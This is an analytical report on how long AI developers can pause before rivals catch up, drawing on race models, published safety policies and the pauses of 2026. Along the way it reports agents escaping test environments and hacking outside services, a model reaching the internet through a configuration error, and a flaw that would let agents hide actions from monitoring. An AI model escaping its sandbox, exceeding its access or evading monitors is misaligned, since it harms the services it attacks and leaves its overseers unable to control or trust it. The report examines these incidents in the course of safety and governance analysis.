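A company could keep buying chips while it pauses training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that waits a year restarts with four times as much. Following the development path it had planned before the pause would then take one eighth of its compute instead of half, and it could use the rest for safety research or for customers.

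The laboratory could also restart faster. In this model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The table applies the same assumptions to pauses of different lengths. The last column shows how long the laboratory would need to make the progress it gave up during the pause.

| Length of pause (months) | Speed on restarting, against its normal speed at that level | Months needed to make up the missed progress |
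|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3× | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.6× | 5.5 |
| 12 | 2× | 7.0 |
| 24 | 4× | 9.7 |

A leader that pauses for a year therefore loses less than a year in the end, so it can keep a smaller reserve. The effect is modest for a four-month pause.

Stockpiled training data and more efficient methods, like stored chips, could allow a fast restart after a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. It warns that companies might generate training data to use later, and that staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. It proposes that auditors check that outside customers are using the compute, and that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data.

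Compute might also grow more slowly. Gan assumes the growth but acknowledges that restraint could change how much companies invest. A company that cannot improve its models may order fewer chips, although it would still need chips to serve more customers.

In Gan's main case, a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower continues is overtaken, but it restarts with 64 times its original compute and still reaches the end of the range first, at month 39.6. This result depends on the follower's own research running at 13% of the leader's speed. A follower that kept r = 1 for three years would be too far ahead for the leader to catch.

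The restart is also a reason to worry about long pauses. In that case, the leader goes from automated programming to AI that surpasses human experts in less than four months, instead of the 18 months it would take at the normal pace. It would have had three years for safety research beforehand, but little time to notice a problem during the jump. A plan for a long pause therefore needs a limit on how fast companies can restart.

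Growing compute helps the follower too. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind, with the same compute as the leader and no diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months, an average r of nearly 1.4. It is faster because it covers the leader's last six months of progress with more chips than the leader had at the time. The follower's own progress would therefore be enough to end the pause earlier than the lag suggests.

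The same growth weakens a pause that both sides have joined. Neither side's models improve, so the gap stays the same, but the later a follower secretly restarts, the faster it can close the gap. In Gan's main case, a follower that secretly restarted on the first day would take 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after a year of compliance, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

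Gan uses this to estimate how long an agreement could last. Inspectors have to catch a cheat while there is still time to respond, so a shorter catch-up time requires more inspection. Eventually inspection costs a country more than it gains from the agreement. With his illustrative values, this happens about 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Nobody has estimated the real values, so I trust the shrinking catch-up time but not the dates.

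### What the follower does once the leader stops

A follower can increase or reduce its effort when the leader stops, which would change r. Economists and AI researchers have studied such choices with race models.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

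Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up has to drop to s − Δ to match its score. Its expected value from winning that way is s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). These are equal when

s = Δ / e

so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to cut corners and overtake. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 pays for a safety level of only 0.3. A pause is a way of spending a lead on safety, and the model suggests that a leader can afford more of it against a rival it trusts.

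The model does not include time, so it cannot show how many months a pause could hold. It does suggest that the follower's temptation grows as the lead shrinks. The follower might therefore push hardest near the end of a pause, whereas in Gan's model it slows down then.

More teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity cuts the chance with two teams to 42%.

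Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50% rather than 67%. This suggests that publishing measurements of the lag could do harm. But the teams in this model choose only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that in a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, where two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The later model seems a better guide to a pause, because companies in a pause have to keep checking on each other.

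Robert Trager, who studies the international politics of technology, and his co-authors have continued this line of work. One of their models, by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), examines how the risk that countries take depends on uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and on how decisive winning is. Decisiveness also affects how long a pause can last. If a lead of a few months gives a country a lasting advantage, the pause has to end before the follower catches up, but if only finishing first matters, a leader with a large stock of chips can wait longer.

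Gan's agreement model treats the follower's choice as part of a game between two governments. With his illustrative values, each government's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one continues and nobody responds, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A follower therefore does best by continuing when the leader stops, unless it expects the leader to find out and restart. The threat to restart is believable, since racing is worth more to the leader than staying paused while the follower continues.

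The leader's threat to restart fails if the race is dangerous enough. When Gan uses the 80% chance of catastrophe from his scenario, the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so the threat doesn't deter the follower from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made racing survivable. The leaders most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the least able to deter a follower early in a pause.

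Rivals might slow down somewhat without any threat. In Gan's model of competing companies, three laboratories race through the 18-month period at full speed, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. When only one adopts the slower pace, the others also slow down, but by less. In the formula, r would fall but stay above f, so the pause would last longer than the lag suggests and still end with a rival overtaking the leader.

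*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race game where unsafe development was faster and helped them catch up. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so a leader's restraint might encourage some restraint in return. These two tendencies would conflict during a pause, because the follower would see a rival behaving safely but would still be behind. The game is very different from a decision by Moonshot or the Chinese government, and its results are not a reason to plan on an r below the measured one.

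## How developers have planned to use a lead and what the pauses of 2026 showed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how far their caution depends on their competitors. In 2026 both also stopped some of their work while competitors carried on, which gives a first look at what a developer loses by pausing briefly.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, the company committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

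Anthropic's main promise applies when it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release for as long as that takes, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to wait if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but may continue in the meantime.

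Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on every developer's models. If one careful company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its promises if competitors did not make similar ones, but he accepts that the company had let people believe it would pause alone.

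Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead "significant". By the estimates earlier in this report, a leading company that pauses alone stays ahead for zero to about three months, so the promise will rarely apply. In 2026 it was most likely to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could first use on the day the new policy took effect. The model was probably about four months of normal progress ahead of the best public one. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 58 days later, and Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence in February about a model OpenAI had not yet shown anyone. The promise also covers only models that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, which is a higher bar than being the best model available. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

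In the April 2025 version of its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

This rule applies however far ahead OpenAI is. A follower six months behind could trigger it by publishing the weights of a model with dangerous hacking skills, because users can remove the model's refusals. Followers can therefore weaken a leader's safeguards well before they catch up. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said there was an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development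 happening outside of OpenAI".

### Amodei's extra year or two

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model repository, and four other services. This incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors persuaded Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the industry had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling later models from the weak ones of the time, but that current models are good subjects for study. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

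Amodei wants companies to keep training rather than halt, but to take longer to align and safeguard each model. He proposes that they admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits, and that governments try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Developers would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking a model past a set level of capability. Companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law to agree on such measures.

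The Anthropic co-founder insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore pairs it with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He needs those measures because the lead alone does not cover the time he wants. Suppose the critical level is 12 months of normal progress away and the nearest Chinese developer is six months behind. At the leaders' normal speed, that developer reaches the critical level in 18 months. To get there first, the American companies can add at most six months, whether they pause and restart or go slowly throughout. The extra time cannot exceed the lead unless the follower slows down.

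A six-month lead gives an extra year only if the follower takes 24 months to make the same 18 months of progress, which is three quarters of the leaders' normal speed. Two extra years would require the follower to move at half speed. In 2025, followers advanced on general capability at around 0.6 or 0.7 of the leaders' speed, so an extra year is conceivable, but their estimated speed on cyber capability was higher than the leaders'.

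Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, in a second essay, Amodei put the usual distance between leading American laboratories at a few months or less, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months. That range is longer than most of the measured lags, but the lead alone would provide an extra year only at the very top of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would bind only the leading companies. A qualified agency could block models that passed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the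 next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for the capability levels, and that he would combine the law with export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

### Budgets for safety work

Other analysts start from the lead and ask how much safety work fits into it. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the possibilities by political will:

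- In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows roughly ten years of slow development.
- In Plan B, the US government makes lengthening the American lead a top priority, and companies have one to three years to spend on safety.
- In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to spend its lead, which gives it one to nine months, probably towards the lower end.
- In Plan D, the leading company will not spend its lead at all, and a small group of staff does what it can.

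The lags measured in 2026 fit Plan C. Even all the American companies together would have a lead of perhaps four to seven months, far less than a year, so American restraint alone cannot make Plan B possible. A government would also have to lengthen the lead by slowing followers.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) includes a branch in which the leading American company slows down after finding that its best model is working against it. The company, only about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, stops relying on that model and builds a more transparent one. The President gives it the computing power of its American competitors to keep it ahead. The slowdown succeeds in the story, but it depends on solving the main alignment problems in months, and the AI Futures Project did not endorse it as a plan.

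The project's later view is that months are not enough. Lifland (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to it, while the government tried to slow China down.

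Lifland and Amodei agree that the lead is short. They disagree mainly about how much work safety still needs. If it needs a year or two, a short lead combined with tighter export controls might provide nearly enough time. If it needs a decade, every lead measured since 2023 is far too short.

### Time for defenders

A lead of a few months may be more useful for preparing for an attack than for solving alignment, because preparation takes less time. AISI's "preparation time" is the interval between the first closed model with a dangerous hacking skill and the first open-weight model with it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, applies the same idea more broadly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that governments cannot stop a capability from spreading for long, because its cost keeps falling. But the first developers reach it before everyone else,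 and society can use the time between, the "adaptation buffer", to build defences, such as better screening of DNA orders before biological skills spread.

A buffer is possible only if somebody builds the dangerous capability first. If the leading companies all stop below that level, nobody learns what the capability looks like or what it can break into, and defenders start preparing only when the first follower reaches it. A pause and a buffer are therefore different ways to use a lead, and a company that wants both has to pause just above the dangerous level and not release the model to the public.

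Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview came close to this. On 7 April 2026 it offered the model only to selected organisations, and two months later it released Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, to the public. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months, so they should have matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills between early August and early November.

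The evidence on whether they did is mixed:

- Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not match it in July, before the window opened, and was far behind on exploit development.
- Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. That would put the match about five months after the announcement, but Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on Chinese developers.
- Epoch AI's October estimate put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Counting back from September, when the model was already out, leads to February or March, slightly before Mythos Preview.
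- Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was above Fable 5 on a general index by 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from its training, though.

Open-weight models had probably come close to Mythos Preview on narrow hacking tasks by the end of the window, but none of these results shows one matching it in a long attack on a whole network, where followers are furthest behind. So the prediction looks about right for single skills and perhaps too short for complete operations.

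OpenAI's account of the same months is similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI said newly released open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier on cyber skills. The company expects broad access to help defenders by making weaknesses cheaper to find and fix. It recommends that organisations start with read-only scans and reviews of alerts, and only later let AI act on their systems. An organisation that needs half a year to follow this advice would use up the whole buffer.

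### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its best models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure path fairly quickly and then cleared its other work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms that smaller training and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but has not said when the hold began. The hold lasted at least 10 days, counting from the announcement, and at most about 39, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found that its own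 agents were probably behind the attack.

OpenAI kept its position despite both measures. xAI and Meta released new models in August, but both were about six months behind the frontier. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic and OpenAI had been almost level before the pause, and afterwards which of them led still depended on the subject.

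OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It restarted them on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but did not announce this until 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of the pause. In Amazon's later software tests, Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by about five points, so the order at the top changed on that measure. But Anthropic had trained the model long before the pause and would have released it anyway.

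Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had the biggest effect on OpenAI's public position. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because of alignment failures. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. Meanwhile, first place on the Artificial Analysis index passed to Google and then to Anthropic. GPT-6.2 was roughly level with Anthropic's best model on release, so OpenAI had lost some weeks at the top but was still in the leading group.

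The commentator Alberto wrote in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that two American companies dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Google caught up within about two months. Another company could do the same under any plan in which only the two current leaders slow down.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also had incidents during cyber evaluations, though less serious ones. On 31 August it announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, but gave no exact dates. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the pause did not keep it from releasing a leading model, whatever its other effects.

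The longer interruption came in November. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible fear of one, caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

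Anthropic was not clearly ahead when it delayed. GPT-6.2 had just matched its best model on one index, and Google was close behind, so the February policy did not require a delay. Anthropic has so far shown more restraint than the policy requires, but Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and the company can end them whenever it likes.

The table compares the length of each interruption with two periods from earlier in this report: nine weeks, the typical time before another leading company overtakes a new record model, and four months, Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models. Each share is the interruption's length divided by one of these periods. Anthropic's August pause is missing because its length is unknown.

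| What stopped | Length in days | Share of a nine-week lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models due for release (August) | 14 | 22% | 11% |
| OpenAI, largest planned training run (to 28 August) | 10–39 | 16–62% | 8–32% |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models (September) | 11 | 17% | 9% |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra withheld (October to November) | 17–47 | 27–75% | 14–39% |
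| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model (November to January) | 42 or more | 67% or more | 34% or more |

None of these interruptions used up a typical lead over another American company, let alone the lead over open-weight developers. Expressing them as shares of a lead also overstates the progress lost, because each company kept doing other research. But OpenAI's interruptions came close together. Its training pauses in August and September totaled 25 days, or 40% of a nine-week lead, and soon afterwards it was withholding a finished model.

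Public rankings are slow to show how far a pause sets a developer back. A model released in September had gone through most of its training before the August pause, and the model that Anthropic will start training in January may not reach the public until well into 2027. The unchanged order at the top in early December is therefore weak evidence of how long Anthropic was delayed. The OpenAI episodes are older, but their full effect may not have appeared yet either.

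### What the time was good for

OpenAI used its eleven-day pause in September to have teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The pause was long enough for OpenAI to repair these before it restarted. OpenAI also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and reported it to the tool's developers.

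The pauses were not enough to resolve every problem. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Anthropic reports similar work on a larger scale. According to Diario TI, it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with over 100 more to follow.

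The work that Amodei calls operational excellence suits short pauses because engineers can tell when a repair is finished, but nobody can say how long it takes to be confident that a model is aligned. OpenAI reopened its research systems within 11 days, but it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's alignment failures.

Some of the new safeguards will also slow OpenAI permanently. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. If that applied to all its research compute, and research speed rose with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, OpenAI would work at about 91% of its normal speed and lose about one month of progress a year. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because OpenAI does not monitor everything this closely. These lasting safeguards seem to delay progress much less than the interruptions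 that led to them.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic released its last three Fable models 84 and 69 days apart, so the wait covers a little under a fifth of the time between releases. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of that time, so a company that released models at Anthropic's pace would do much of its capabilities research with the previous generation.

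Critics consider a 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog beside the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. Even if six more generations of Claude separated today's models from the dangerous ones, which he calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 12 weeks. The AI Futures Project's proposal that companies use only models at least nine months old for this research is much stricter, and would also use up much more of a leader's lead.

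### Whether followers make restraint futile

Opponents of slowing down argue that someone else will take the lead. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied the same month that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. His position is milder than Trump's, since he thinks companies can judge such delays for themselves. After Amodei's second essay, some critics pointed to Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October while Anthropic was asking the government for a speed limit.

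China's government did not sound eager to join either. Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. Amodei had invited that reaction by combining the offer of cooperation with tighter chip controls. Measures that would make an American slowdown last longer also make an agreement with China harder to reach, and Lifland and Amodei weigh these two effects differently.

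Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for companies that can afford large legal teams would protect the incumbents from competition, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. These objections would apply even if followers were years behind.

The claim that restraint is futile is partly right among American companies, where the median lead is about nine weeks and a company that stops alone for three months will fall behind. Amodei concludes that voluntary restraint is not enough and that the law should bind every frontier company, because a single one that ignored the rules could endanger the public. If a law bound all the American companies, the nearest follower outside it would be Chinese and months behind, not weeks. Trump has so far preferred voluntary steps. In September he and six technology companies signed the White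 House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says encourages outside evaluators across the industry but which does not require anyone to slow down.

The evidence of 2026 does not support the claim that short pauses are futile against competition from China. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay each used at most about a third of a four-month lead. The claim is much stronger for the slowdowns of a year or two that Amodei and Lifland want, because a follower that kept its speed would overtake the American companies before the slowdown ended. Lifland accepts this, so he would use a pause to start negotiations, not to replace them.

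How long a company can pause also depends on how much it loses by falling behind. Anthropic's February policy assumes that a company that drops back loses its influence over safety. Amodei now writes that setting a good example works best from the front but "still works to some extent" from behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that if Anthropic can pull others towards safer practices from second place, its case for racing to stay first is weaker, since racing also pushes everyone else to go faster. On that view, a company could pause for longer than its lead and keep some influence. It would still lose customers and revenue, and if it fell a year behind, few others would probably follow its example.
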